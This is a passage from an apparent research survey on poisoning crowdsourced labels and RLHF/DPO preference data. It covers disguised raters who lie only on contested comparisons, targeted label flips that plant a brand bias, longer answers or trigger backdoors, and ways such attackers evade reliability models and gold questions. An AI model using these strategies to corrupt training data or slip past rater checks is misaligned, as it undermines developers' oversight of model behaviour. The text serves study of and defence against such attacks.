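Attackers who answered at random or always opposed the inferred answer achieved far less than the disguised attackers. The Dawid–Skene model estimated very low reliability for those who always opposed the inferred answer, but its estimates for the disguised attackers were as high as for reliable honest raters.

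On the smiles, two disguised attackers used 500 votes to change more than 10% of the accepted labels, or at least 213. Each attacker gave 250 labels, fewer than the average honest rater. Some of the label changes may have come indirectly, through the altered weights of other raters.

The number of labels per item partly explains the differences between datasets. Attackers supplied about the same share of the labels in every dataset, but random disagreement produces fewer close votes when each item has more raters. If honest raters are independently right 80% of the time and all votes have equal weight, three attackers facing eight honest raters can decide the outcome on about 20% of items. With seven attackers and twenty honest raters, that falls to 9%.

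However, the product pairs had the fewest labels per item and still changed less often than the smiles, probably because most product pairs obviously do not match, whereas smiles are hard to judge. Even the majority vote in the smile test by Whitehill and colleagues was right only 72% of the time. A task like that has many contested items. But the three datasets differ in several ways, so the study can't separate the effect of contested items from that of few labels.

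Tahmasebian and colleagues object to this measure because it counts a changed label as a success for the attacker even if the label was wrong before and is right now. This could matter a lot for the smile labels. If 72% of them had been right before the attack and the changes had fallen evenly on right and wrong labels, a change rate of 50% would mean that 36% of all labels became wrong and 14% became right. A rate of 50% is still very bad, since replacing every accepted label with a coin toss would also change about half of them.

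### Attackers who choose their items

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Black-Box Data Poisoning Attacks on Crowdsourcing*, let attackers choose which items to label (this is not the group behind Crowd-BT). Their attackers look for items on which honest raters disagreed, which makes this the closest published match to a concentrated attack. The attackers do not know which model the developer uses, so they plan against a substitute and hope the attack carries over. Chen and colleagues count only correct labels that become wrong, which avoids the objection to Miao's measure.

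In one experiment, they tested whether gold questions would expose such attackers. Two attackers each labelled as many items as an average honest rater, and the developer checked everyone on ten items drawn at random.

| Dataset and task | Honest labels per item | Attackers' reliability | Honest raters' reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temp: which event came first | 10 | 0.754 | 0.840 |
| RTE: does one sentence follow from another | 10 | 0.741 | 0.835 |
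| Sentiment: opinion about a company | 20 | 0.869 | 0.795 |
| ER: are two products the same | 3 | 0.905 | 0.786 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attackers look more able than normal raters on average, but this fits only the last two datasets. On the first two, attackers scored about nine points lower. Over all four, the two groups' averages are almost equal, at 0.817 and 0.814.

Even the lower scores would be hard to act on. With ten questions, a developer who removed everyone with fewer than seven right answers would catch about 21% of raters whose true accuracy is 75.4% and remove 6% of those whose accuracy is 84%. Because the questions were a random sample, an attacker who lies on a minority of items will answer most of the questions correctly.

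Miao's attackers scored well below honest raters on the same gold test, although the Dawid–Skene model had estimated that they were reliable. The results differ because the model scores raters against its own inferred answers, which a successful attack has already shifted towards the attackers, while the gold test uses answers that attackers can't change.

Attackers also did more damage when they chose their items. Two of the datasets, the product pairs and the opinions about companies, are the same size as those of Miao and colleagues. On the opinions, attackers with random items changed at most about 2% of labels, even when they made up 27% of the raters. In the same model, five attackers who chose their items made 14% of the correct labels wrong, though they were under 6% of the raters. They could all vote on the same items, where twenty honest raters had left a small margin.

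### Does modelling difficulty help the attackers?

Chen and colleagues planned attacks against four substitute models and ran each attack on eight targets, including GLAD. Another target, ZenCrowd, gives each rater a single reliability, treats both labels as equally likely, and does not model item difficulty. If modeling difficulty makes attackers' votes look like honest disagreement over hard items, GLAD should do worse than ZenCrowd under the same attack.

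The table gives the percentage of correct labels that became wrong, with GLAD first and ZenCrowd second.

| Attack planned against | Temp | RTE | Sentiment | ER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 57 / 56 | 59 / 99 | 0 / 0 | 2 / over 99 |
| Weighted majority voting | 15 / 15 | 49 / 94 | 24 / 0.2 | 1 / over 99 |
| ZenCrowd | 19 / 18 | 52 / 79 | 10 / 10 | 1 / 92 |
| Dawid–Skene | 27 / 27 | 29 / 31 | 13 / 13 | 87 / 95 |

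GLAD did clearly worse in only one of the 16 cases, on the sentiment data. The two models were nearly equal in the other sentiment cases and on Temp. On RTE, GLAD lost far fewer labels to three of the four attacks, and on ER its advantage was very large, except when the attack had been planned against the Dawid–Skene model.

Outvoting honest raters can't by itself explain the ZenCrowd figures close to 100%, since the first attack overturned only 54% of the ER labels that majority voting had right. Most likely, the attackers pushed the honest raters' estimated reliability below one half, so ZenCrowd began to count honest votes as evidence for the opposite label. This is the label-flip symmetry again, resolved in the attackers' favor.

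GLAD may resist this because its clarity parameter can protect honest raters' reliability estimates as well as attackers'. When attackers outvote honest raters on some items, GLAD can attribute the conflict to low clarity and keep the high estimates that honest raters got from items where they agreed. But difficulty can't be the whole explanation, because the Dawid–Skene model has no difficulty parameter and lost only 6%, 4% and 2% of its ER labels to the first three attacks.

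The comparison therefore gives no general support to the idea that estimating difficulty makes a model easier to attack, but it doesn't refute the idea either, because none of the four attacks was planned against GLAD. An attacker who knew GLAD was in use could concentrate on items where its penalty is smallest. This kind of knowledge can matter a great deal. On ER, the loss under Dawid–Skene rose from 6% or less to 93% when the attackers planned against that model.

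### How much work the attackers did

Chen and colleagues describe their attackers as a very small minority. In the comparison above, the five attackers on each dataset made up between 3% and 6% of the raters, but each labelled half of all the items, so their share of the labels was much larger.

| Dataset | Attackers' share of raters | Attackers' share of labels | Attacker's workload relative to an average honest rater |
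|---|---|---|---|
| Temp | 6% | 20% | 4 times |
| RTE | 3% | 20% | 8 times |
| Sentiment | 6% | 11% | 2 times |
| ER | 3% | 45% | 29 times |

On ER, five attackers could put five votes on an item that had three honest ones, so they could outvote the honest raters even when all three agreed. The results on that dataset are therefore better evidence of what happens when attackers supply nearly half the labels than of how well false votes can be concealed among honest disagreements.

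The effect also seems to rise steeply as each attacker labels more items. In a separate test with five attackers on Temp, the Dawid–Skene model lost fewer than 6% of its correct labels when each attacker labelled 40% of the items. It lost 27% in the comparison above, where each labelled half. The feedback between answers and abilities may have produced a tipping point, though the attack could also have been tuned differently.

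Judging half of all items would be an unusual workload for one rater of preference data. In MultiPref, it would mean about 5,200 comparisons, while the average rater judged about 180. A developer who limits comparisons per rater would force the attacker to control many accounts.

Access to the honest votes matters just as much. In one test by Chen and colleagues, attackers saw the honest labels for only 30% of items and labelled only those. They attacked weighted majority voting, with five attackers on three datasets and one on ER. The success rate fell to 1.84% on Temp, 1.39% on RTE, 0.16% on the sentiment data (one or two labels in a thousand) and 0.30% on ER. The absolute damage was small, though the attack still beat Miao's on every dataset and Chen and colleagues call it effective on the items whose labels were visible.

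### Attackers who can't see other votes

Most raters on a labelling platform see only their own items. *Crowdsourcing Under Data Poisoning Attacks*, the comparison by Tahmasebian and colleagues, includes a simple attack for this case. The attackers answer a chosen set of target items wrongly and everything else truthfully. They need to know the right answers but not anyone else's votes.

Tahmasebian and colleagues tested this attack on the same product and company datasets, with targets making up 20% and 10% of the items. The overall accuracy of the Dawid–Skene model and a Bayesian relative of it stayed high, and rose as more attackers joined, because the attackers answered the other items correctly. On the targets, these two models were affected the most of the eight methods tested. Yet the Dawid–Skene model had been one of the two most robust methods against attackers who lied on every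 item. It learns from each rater's record, which protects it against those attackers but helps attackers who are honest most of the time.

This supports the idea that a concentrated attack doesn't need a difficulty parameter or a view of the honest votes. But when the share of targeted items grew large enough, the two models' accuracy recovered, because attackers who lied more often were easier to recognise. When attackers mixed truth and lies regardless of the item, they did the most damage with a moderate share of truthful answers. With a larger share, the truthful answers helped the developer more than the lies hurt.

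The two methods that held up better on the targets were a neural network with no explicit reliability score for each rater and a softened form of majority voting that penalises raters for their part in conflicts. As in the other studies, more labels per item also protected the results. With synthetic data and one attacker in five raters, accuracy rose with the number of labels per item.

However, the study can't show whether contested items make better targets or whether difficulty estimates protect attackers. Tahmasebian and colleagues assume that all items are equally hard for the average rater, and they did not test GLAD. Their targets were therefore ordinary items, where an honest majority was presumably harder to overturn than on contested ones.

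Later work mostly studies other kinds of data or other attackers. *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems* (2021) attacks methods that average numerical estimates, where a liar can shift the result without outvoting anybody. In *Defending Data Poisoning Attacks in DP-Based Crowdsensing*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2024) study sensor readings to which honest participants add random noise for privacy. Their attackers hide false readings within that noise, much as a concentrated attacker hides lies within honest disagreement. They also survey earlier attacks and describe the same general strategy of agreeing with the majority where a result is unlikely to change.

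### Tests on preference data

Most published attacks on preference data leave out the stage at which a developer combines several raters' votes. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) considers a malicious rater who can change only which response wins, and calls this arguably the most realistic threat. It calculates the fewest changes needed to steer a reward model to a chosen target. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) solves a similar problem for language models trained directly on comparisons, and *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) tests defences against such changes.

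In all three, the attack changes labels in a finished dataset. The two 2026 studies treat each comparison as having one recorded outcome, so the attacker has no other votes to overcome and no reliability score to protect. These studies can show how much harm a given set of wrong labels does, but not whether a dishonest rater could get those labels accepted.

Studies with several raters per item tend to use attackers whose honesty doesn't depend on the item, such as the fake raters in the experiments by Shejole and colleagues on pairs of faces. *STABLEVAL* (2026), which simulates human evaluation of AI systems, varies the share of adversarial raters (up to 40%) and the share of hard items as separate settings, so it doesn't test adversaries who lie only on the hard items. All the methods it compared still ranked the systems with over 98.8% accuracy, but a ranking averages over many items and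 can stay accurate despite many wrong labels.

The largest recent test uses Community Notes, the system in which users of the social network X rate notes that add context to posts. *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (2026) proposes learning a weight for each rater and tests this on real ratings. The researchers turned between 1,000 and 100,000 of the 172,780 active raters into attackers. A third of the attackers voted along ideological lines, a third voted at random, and a third rated every note as helpful. The attackers' average weight fell to between 0.46 and 0.63, compared with about 1 for honest raters. The setting is relevant because notes are often contested, but none of the attackers built a good record on clear notes so that they could lie about disputed ones.

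No published experiment appears to have tested a concentrated attack on preference data with overlapping votes and a model of rater ability, and no attack seems to have been designed against GLAD. The closest results therefore come from tasks with right answers, such as matching products, and all three main studies include the same two datasets.

Some evidence from conversational data suggests that a few votes can decide contested labels even when every rater is honest. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (Liu, Guo and Conitzer, 2026) used a dataset in which 104 people had judged whether chatbot responses were unsafe. It simulated a developer who collects only three judgments for each of 104 responses. Each person judges three responses, and the gender balance on each response stays fixed. Whoever assigns the work can use people's past judgments to predict who will find which response unsafe.

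In one split of the data, a model trained on judgments collected this way flagged 72% of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% when the assignment ignored past judgments. The size of the effect varies greatly, and in another split the figures were 5% and 0%. With three votes per response, the choice of raters can matter as much as their honesty. Every vote here was honest, so a low reliability score would have been unfair to the rater, and removing "bad" raters would not have addressed the cause.

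## What wrong labels on contested comparisons do to the trained model

An attacker could reverse many labels without being detected and still do little harm, because many contested comparisons are near ties. When two responses are almost equally good, the developer loses almost nothing by training on the wrong winner.

The Bradley–Terry model quantifies this objection to premise 5. If honest raters prefer response A to response B 55% of the time, A's score is ln(0.55/0.45) = 0.20 higher than B's. If they prefer A 90% of the time, A's score is 2.20 higher. A language model that learns to give B instead of A therefore loses eleven times as much reward in the second case.

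### When wrong labels do little harm

Wrong labels scattered at random generally weaken the trained model's preferences without reversing them. If someone reverses 30% of all labels at random, a preference with probability p becomes 0.3 + 0.4p, so 90% becomes 66% and 55% becomes 52%. A reward model also fits one network to thousands of comparisons, so wrong labels that favour a long answer in one place and a short one in another largely cancel out.

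The objection fails when raters miss a difference that matters. When raters compare the two programs for finding a median, 60% choose the correct one. Their votes imply a lead of only 0.41, but a user who relies on the faulty program gets wrong answers. The reward model already undervalues correctness in such cases because most raters are guessing, and a few dishonest votes can make it favour the faulty program.

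The objection also fails when the dishonest votes all favour the same feature. Even if every comparison is a perfect tie, so that no single wrong label does any harm, the reward model learns to reward that feature everywhere.

### How many labels reverse a preference

Suppose the developer trains on every vote without combining them first. Honest raters prefer A with probability p, and a share e of the labels is always B. A label then favours A with probability (1 − e)p, which falls below one half once e exceeds 1 − 1/(2p).

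| Honest preference for A | Share of false labels that reverses it | Preference for A when e = 10% | Fall in fitted log-odds when e = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 9.1% | 49.5% | 0.22 |
| 60% | 16.7% | 54% | 0.25 |
| 75% | 33.3% | 67.5% | 0.37 |
| 90% | 44.4% | 81% | 0.75 |
| 99% | 49.5% | 89.1% | 2.49 |

It takes few false labels to reverse a contested preference, but the same share of false labels changes the score gap more on clear comparisons, because votes for B are rare there. At p = 90%, the false labels raise B's share from 10% to 19%, almost doubling it, while at p = 55% they raise it only from 45% to 50.5%. For a small share e of false labels, the log-odds fall by about e/(1 − p).

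An attacker who concentrates wrong labels on contested comparisons protects their reputation but gives up the larger shifts in the model that wrong labels on clear comparisons would cause. The attack still reverses the model's rankings there, and these reversals on contested comparisons matter most if the developer uses only the ranking of responses, for example to pick the best of several drafts.

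Combining the votes into majority labels before training can increase the effect. In the earlier example of 60–40 comparisons with four votes each, where one rater in ten is an attacker, the attackers lower the fitted log-odds by 0.25 when the model is trained on raw votes and by 0.37 when it is trained on majority labels. If the attackers' votes also carry 1.5 times the weight of honest ones, the drop is 0.66.

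### How a small bonus grows

Suppose an attacker wants a chatbot to mention a certain brand, and honest raters don't care whether an answer mentions it. If the attacker sets 10% of the labels to favour the answer with the brand, that answer wins 0.9 × 50% + 10% = 55% of the time. The reward model learns a log-odds bonus of 0.20 for the brand, the same as a slightly better answer would get.

With 10,000 such comparisons, chance would typically move the brand's share by half a percentage point, so the reward model can easily pick up a lead of five points. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Selective Tie Learning* that a model learns to rely on an irrelevant feature if the feature is more common among winners or tends to accompany real quality. Both are properties of the data's source, so more labels from the same raters wouldn't remove them and would only make the bonus more precise.

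The next stage of training can turn this small bonus into a large change in behaviour. Developers train the language model to earn more reward, with a penalty for moving away from its original behaviour. In the standard formulation, the best trade-off multiplies the original probability of each response by

exp(reward / penalty weight)

and rescales the results to add up to 100%. Papers usually call the penalty weight β, but it has nothing to do with GLAD's clarity. A bonus of 0.20 with a penalty weight of 0.1 multiplies the odds of a mention by e², or about 7.4. The table assumes that the original model mentions the brand in 20% of its answers, and that the mention is unrelated to anything else the reward measures.

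| Penalty weight | Answers that mention the brand after training |
|---|---|
| 1 | 23% |
| 0.1 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 93% |

Training may stop short of this optimum. The calculation gives the same result for a genuine improvement worth 0.20, so a developer can't suppress the false bonus with a stronger penalty without also losing small real gains. Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024) used a penalty weight of 0.1 in most of their experiments in *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* and found that lower values made a model easier to corrupt with false labels.

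An older experiment, *RLHFPoison* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2023), found this kind of growth in practice. The team, which is not the one behind HelpSteer3-Preference, wanted a model to write longer answers without becoming noticeably more harmful. They flipped 5% of the labels in a harmlessness dataset, always in favour of the longer response. In the main version, they flipped only comparisons where a clean reward model gave the two responses similar scores. They then trained a reward model on the altered data and used it to train LLaMA-7B, a small language model.

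| | No attack | Flips on small reward gaps | Flips regardless of gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model scores the longer response higher | 42% | 50% | 52% |
| Reward model scores the safer response higher | 70% | 69% | 66% |
| Average answer length, in tokens (word pieces) | 63 | 86 | 116 |
| Harmful answers | 7.4% | 9.9% | 16.7% |

Flipping labels on pairs with small gaps lowered the reward model's accuracy on safety by only one point, but it made answers 36% longer. Training the language model for longer against the corrupted reward made it more vulnerable. In another test, flipping 5% of labels to favor responses with more exclamation marks raised the measured frequency of exclamation marks in the model's answers from 1.7% to 76%.

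This is the closest published result to the harm a concentrated attack could do, but the attackers saw the whole dataset and changed its labels directly, so they didn't have to outvote anyone. A small gap between a reward model's scores also doesn't mean that honest raters would disagree, since the reward model may miss differences that people notice.

### Which flipped comparisons do the most damage

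An attacker who wants to make a model worse in general does best by flipping comparisons with large gaps. Small-gap flips are better for adding a bias with few side effects, such as the bias toward longer answers, though they add less of it than large-gap flips do.

Pathmanathan and colleagues provided early evidence about comparisons with large gaps between the two responses. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model. In a dataset of 42,537 harmlessness comparisons, they flipped the labels where a cleanly trained model separated the two responses most. When they also added a trigger phrase to the prompts, flipping 0.5% of the data this way did as much harm as flipping 4–5% at random. Without the trigger, they had to flip 25% to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. Raters normally can't edit prompts, so the result without the trigger is more relevant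 to them. It suggests that general damage requires flipping a very large share of the labels.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) separated general damage from damage to one ability. They trained reward models on about 102,000 safety comparisons with up to 5% of the labels flipped. In one method they chose the flips at random, and in another they chose the comparisons with the largest reward gaps. In a third, they used an interpretability tool to find 32 safety-related features inside the reward model, then flipped the comparisons in which the winner led by the most on those features. The table gives the larger model's RewardBench scores after 5% of the labels were flipped. RewardBench tests whether a reward model picks the better of two responses.

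| Flipped labels | Safety | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| Random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| Largest reward gaps | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| Strongest safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Large-gap flips reduced the chat score nearly to chance, so any ordinary test would have revealed the problem. Flips chosen by feature did more harm to safety and none to chat. Even flipping 0.5% of the labels, about 500, reduced the safety score to 86.9, compared with 94.7 for random flips.

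These results confirm that consistent errors damage a chosen ability more than scattered ones do. But they are a poor match for an attack concentrated on contested comparisons, because honest raters probably agree on comparisons in which one response is much safer.

If the attacker wants a particular finished model, the reward gap is the wrong thing to look at. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* analyses DPO for a simplified model whose preferences depend linearly on numerical features of the text. Each flipped label then changes the training gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the model, by a fixed amount:

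penalty weight × (features of one response − features of the other)

In this formula, the effect of flipping a label depends on how much the two responses differ and in what direction, not on the share of honest raters who preferred the winner. Flipping the label on two similar greetings has almost no effect, but flipping it on a long answer and a short one has a large effect even if raters were evenly split. The effects of multiple flips add up when they push in the same direction and partly cancel otherwise.

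The formula also sets a lower bound on the number of flips an attacker needs, equal to the size of the gradient the flips must cancel divided by twice the penalty weight. If the available comparisons differ in many unrelated directions, a small set of flips may not be enough. In one test on 50 real comparisons, seven flips produced almost exactly the intended model. But the researchers had defined that model by choosing seven labels to flip, so they already knew that seven flips could produce it.

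*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* compares three ways of choosing which preference labels to flip. Each attack flipped 30% of 160,000 comparisons from Reddit, which the researchers call a severe stress test. The first attack chose labels at random, and the second chose the comparisons with the largest feature differences. The third chose flips to move the trained model toward a target whose parameters are as far from the starting point as the clean model's, but in the opposite direction.

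The table gives the distance between the finished model and one trained on clean labels, measured by how differently the two models spread probability over 100 candidate responses to each prompt. Zero means no difference. The second column gives the distance with a defence that drops the 30% of comparisons with the largest feature differences, and the third with one that corrects for random label errors using the true error rate.

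| Flips | No defence | Drop largest differences | Correct for random errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.041 | 0.039 | 0.010 |
| Largest feature differences | 0.155 | 0.018 | 0.304 |
| Aimed at a target | 0.289 | 0.335 | 1.079 |

The targeted flips did seven times as much damage as random ones. The correction for random errors was the best defence when the errors were random, but it made the result almost four times worse against the targeted attack. A developer who treats dishonest votes as ordinary noise can therefore get a worse result than one who does nothing.

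The experiment used a small linear model on top of fixed text features, so the distances don't carry over to large language models. An attacker limited to contested comparisons would also have fewer labels to choose from, and no published test measures how much that would weaken the attack.

Other studies assume attackers who can also influence the responses. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), the attackers added comparisons whose winning response mentioned a chosen subject, such as Coca Cola or refugees, in a chosen tone. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyses how many comparisons an attacker would need to add for training to produce a target model. In one test in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025), 10% of 2,000 comparisons were poisoned. The attacker's content then appeared in 5% of open-ended answers, and scores on a general knowledge test did not change significantly.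 These results also suggest that a model can pick up a specific bias while its general scores stay normal, but a rater who only chooses between given responses has less power than these attackers.

### Dropping contested comparisons

Many developers drop or down-weight contested comparisons, which can improve a model even when there is no attacker. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (2025) defines difficult comparisons as those with a high loss on held-out data, meaning that a trained model predicts their labels poorly. Leaving them out improved DPO for four models on two datasets. The gain was larger on the dataset known to contain wrong labels, so some of the difficult comparisons were probably just mislabelled.

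*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) divides the comparisons in UltraFeedback, a dataset scored by AI models, into three groups by the gap between the two responses' scores. Training on 5,000 comparisons with large gaps gave better results than training on 5,000 with small gaps.

Getting close comparisons right can even make a model's own answers worse. In *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025) tested two versions of a method that uses the strength of each preference. One represented all comparisons equally and predicted held-out labels about eight percentage points more accurately than the nearest baseline. The other used strong preferences more often, and its model wrote better responses. This supports the near-tie objection, at least for labels that contain no deliberate bias.

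Other results suggest that difficult comparisons can be useful for training. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) keeps the comparisons with the smallest implicit reward gaps and reports better results than training on the full dataset. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* also cites evidence that removing difficult comparisons can hurt performance on tests of trustworthiness. The studies disagree partly because they define difficulty differently. A high loss can indicate a wrong label, while a small gap can indicate something the model has yet to learn. None of these measures is disagreement among human raters.

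Dropping every contested comparison would remove all the labels overturned by a concentrated attack, but a developer with four votes per comparison can't identify every contested comparison. Suppose again that honest raters don't care about a brand, that one rater in ten always votes for it, and that the developer keeps only comparisons with unanimous votes.

| Labels used for training | Comparisons kept | Brand wins | Bonus in the kept labels |
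|---|---|---|---|
| Every vote | 100% | 55% | 0.20 |
| Majority label, ties broken at random | 100% | 57% | 0.30 |
| Unanimous comparisons only | 13% | 69% | 0.80 |

The filter removes most of these comparisons, but the rest are much more biased, because a unanimous vote for the brand is more than twice as likely as one against it. The total number of misleading labels still falls, and the brand's lead in wins per 100 comparisons drops from 15 with majority voting to 5 after the filter. The filter reduces the reward model's bonus for the brand by about two thirds if the training data contains plenty of other evidence that the brand doesn't matter, but increases the bonus if these comparisons are the main evidence. Clear comparisons provide little evidence about the brand, since differences in quality decide them whether or not it appears.

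A gentler approach is to train on the estimated probability that each response is better, instead of a single winner. When two attackers overturned a 6–4 split in the earlier example, GLAD gave the wrong response only a 52% probability of being better at a clarity of 0.1. One such label has almost no effect on the reward model. If thousands of such labels all favoured the brand, the bonus would still be about 0.10, half the bonus from the raw votes in the first example.

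Filtering does more harm when a comparison is hard but not tied. Without attackers, the four raters are unanimous about the two median programs only 16% of the time, and they are right in 84% of those cases. The kept labels are more accurate than majority labels, which are right 65% of the time, but the reward model is trained on only about a sixth as many examples of subtle bugs. When one in ten raters is an attacker, the kept labels are right only 66% of the time.

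*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) argues that a model can't learn which responses are best unless the comparisons include excellent ones, so a filter should keep these as well as clear preferences. Raters may well disagree about which of two excellent answers is better, and a filter that keeps only the comparisons they agree on would then discard those that a good model needs to improve further.

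Shi and colleagues found a similar limit when they removed the comparisons that ranked lowest on their safety features. For the larger model, removing 4% of the data raised the safety score from 94.9 to 96.5, but removing 10% raised it only to 95.8. They suggest that heavier filtering discards rare borderline cases that help the reward model generalise.

Another weakness of filters that rely on a model is that they can remove correct labels. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of comparisons in popular datasets, a reward model scores the losing response at least as high as the winner, and proposes removing these comparisons. This would catch many flipped labels, but it would also remove correct ones wherever the reward model fails to penalize a flaw that most raters also miss. Against the attack on answer length, Wang and colleagues tried removing the 5% of comparisons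 with the highest training loss. The average answer shrank from 86 to 77 tokens, still well above the original 63, and harmful answers rose from 9.9% to 12.0%.

Near ties can also be useful if their labels are honest. If two answers are equally good and only one mentions the brand, choosing the winner by coin toss trains the reward model not to favor the brand. Moya and colleagues create such ties by changing an irrelevant feature of a response and picking the winner at random. Adding one of these ties for each attacked comparison would reduce the brand's share of wins from 55% to 52.5%, and its bonus from 0.20 to 0.10. The developer has to know or guess which feature to change, though, and a tie has no effect if the model already scores both versions equally. Some training methods are instead meant to infer ties and flipped labels separately, so the ties can be kept and the flips corrected.

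## Evidence that can expose a concentrated attack

A developer who wants to keep contested comparisons has to tell liars from honest raters who guessed wrong. A rater's votes on the contested comparisons alone can be much better evidence for this than a single ability estimate, which is poor evidence.

### Accuracy below chance

Honest raters who can't tell which of two responses is better should still be right about half the time, and GLAD assumes that they never do worse. An attacker who knows the better response and votes against it is always wrong. If experts settle the answers to ten contested comparisons, a rater who guessed would have gotten all ten wrong with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001. For twenty, the probability is about one in a million.

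Ten wrong answers are good evidence against a rater the developer already suspects, but weak evidence when the developer is searching through a thousand raters. The table shows how many of 1,000 honest raters would get every answer wrong by chance.

| Honest raters' accuracy on these comparisons | 10 out of 10 wrong | 20 out of 20 wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.1 | under 0.001 |
| 50% | 1 | 0.001 |
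| 40% | 6 | 0.04 |
| 30% | 28 | 0.8 |

The last two rows matter because honest raters fall below 50% when a fluent but wrong response misleads them. The developer should then compare a rater with others who judged the same comparisons, rather than with the 50% expected from guessing.

The calculation also assumes that a rater's errors are independent. But a rater who takes "helpful" to mean supportive will make the same error on every comparison in which the experts took it to mean informative. The test therefore works best where experts can point to a mistake, such as a bug in a program, and less well on near ties and matters of taste, which have no right answer.

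The developer's choice of comparisons can also create false alarms. Suppose four raters are each right 60% of the time. When one of them disagrees with the other three, that rater is right only 31% of the time. If the developer checked each rater only on ten comparisons where that rater was the lone dissenter, one honest rater in 40 would be wrong on all ten. The choice of comparisons must therefore not depend on how the rater under examination voted.

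Settling the answers takes expert time, but the amount is manageable because each settled comparison can be used to check several raters. Each comparison in MultiPref has four votes, so checking ten votes from each of its 227 raters would require experts to settle at least 568 comparisons, about 5% of the dataset. Checking twenty votes from each rater would require at least 11%.

Attackers may get some comparisons right, so a sensible rule allows for some correct answers. For example, a rule could flag any rater who gets at most three out of twenty right. A guesser would do this with probability 0.0013, which is about as rare as a guesser getting ten out of ten wrong. If an attacker votes wrongly 80% of the time, this rule flags them 41% of the time, while a rule that requires ten wrong out of ten flags them 11% of the time.

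The attacker must also know the right answer. Honest raters in the earlier example chose the correct median program only 60% of the time, so an attacker who is no better at finding bugs and reverses each judgement is right 40% of the time. To have a 50% chance of catching this attacker while falsely flagging one in a thousand raters who guess at random, the developer would need about 240 settled comparisons. That is more than the average MultiPref rater judged.

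A careful attacker can avoid falling below chance by lying less often. If honest raters are right with probability p, an attacker can lie on a share 1 − 1/(2p) of contested comparisons and still be right half the time. When p is 60%, that share is one in six. A few attackers who lie this rarely will change few labels, so the test limits the damage even if it detects none of them.

Measuring accuracy does not, however, expose an attacker who always favours a certain brand. If the branded response is the better one in half of the contested comparisons, this attacker is right 50% of the time. The developer has to count how often the rater chose the branded response instead of how often the rater was right. A rater who doesn't care about the brand again has a probability of 0.001 of choosing it ten times out of ten.

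But the developer may not know which feature the attacker favours. Checking 1,000 raters for 100 possible features takes 100,000 tests, and about 98 of them would show ten out of ten by chance. Requiring twenty out of twenty would reduce the expected number of false alarms to about 0.1. Honest raters also have consistent tastes, so a strong lean towards short answers shows little about motive, though one towards a single company's products is more suspicious.

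### Gold questions

Developers already check raters with gold questions, which have known and usually obvious answers. These questions can catch raters who don't read the responses, but a concentrated attacker can pass them with the same score as an honest rater.

Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, say that golden questions should have near-certain answers and look like the rest of the work. A question on which opinion splits evenly makes a poor golden question, because you can't tell from a wrong answer whether the rater thought about it.

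Their method uses a reward model to estimate the probability that people will prefer each response, then picks the comparisons with probabilities furthest from 50%. On most of the six preference datasets they tested, the reward model matched the human label more than 90% of the time in the tenth of comparisons with the most extreme probabilities. They suggest that human experts could then remove any doubtful comparisons from those selected.

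Liu and colleagues also ran an experiment with 90 raters on Prolific, a recruitment site for studies. Some gold questions came from this method, and others contained an instruction to select a certain option. They split the raters into those who got every gold question right and those who missed at least one, then compared the two groups' accuracy on the ordinary questions. The gap was larger with the realistic gold questions, which supports using them against carelessness, the problem the study set out to reduce.

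The paper describes two models of preference labelling in which a rater's commitment runs from 0 to 1. In one, an uncommitted rater sometimes chooses at random. In the other, commitment multiplies the reward gap, as competence does in the Boltzmann-rational model. Neither can represent a rater who is committed on clear comparisons and dishonest on contested ones.

Easy gold questions can even help the attacker. If the developer enters the known answers into GLAD, the attacker gets full credit for each correct vote on a clear item. This raises the attacker's estimated ability, which gives their votes more weight on contested comparisons. Chen and colleagues drew their gold questions at random from all items, so some were contested, but most attackers' scores were still hard to act on.

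Hard gold questions would be more useful, but they are expensive and their answers can be doubtful. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* (2016) points out that gold questions may also fail when participants collude, as students might when grading one another.

Random mistakes in the answer key do limited harm. If 10% of the recorded answers are wrong, an honest rater with a true accuracy of 60% scores 58%, and an attacker who always lies scores 10%. Shared taste among the experts does more harm, because it can make an honest rater with the opposite taste score like the attacker.

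A developer can avoid much of this doubt by planting a flaw. An expert takes a correct program, adds a subtle bug to a copy, and pairs the two versions. The right answer is then certain, but only some raters will find it. If honest raters are right 60% of the time, flagging anyone with three or fewer right answers on twenty such questions would flag about one honest rater in 20,000. The method of Liu and colleagues would tend to leave out a question like this, because a reward model that failed to detect the bug would not select the question as a certain one.

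An attacker who cares about politics can still answer honestly about bugs. Hard gold questions must therefore cover the subjects someone might want to lie about, which often have no agreed answers.

Raters may also adjust to the pass mark. Liu and colleagues analyse a developer who pays a bonus to anyone whose estimated commitment reaches a pass mark. As the number of questions n grows, a rater can reduce their effort to just above the mark and still expect the bonus. The developer's loss compared with an ideal contract then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), so going from 25 questions to 100 reduces it by a factor of about 2.4. Attackers have a similar advantage in Zheng and colleagues' study of sensor data, where the defender removes suspicious participants with a likelihood-ratio test. The attackers know the test and shape their false readings to pass it.

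### Models of raters who lie selectively

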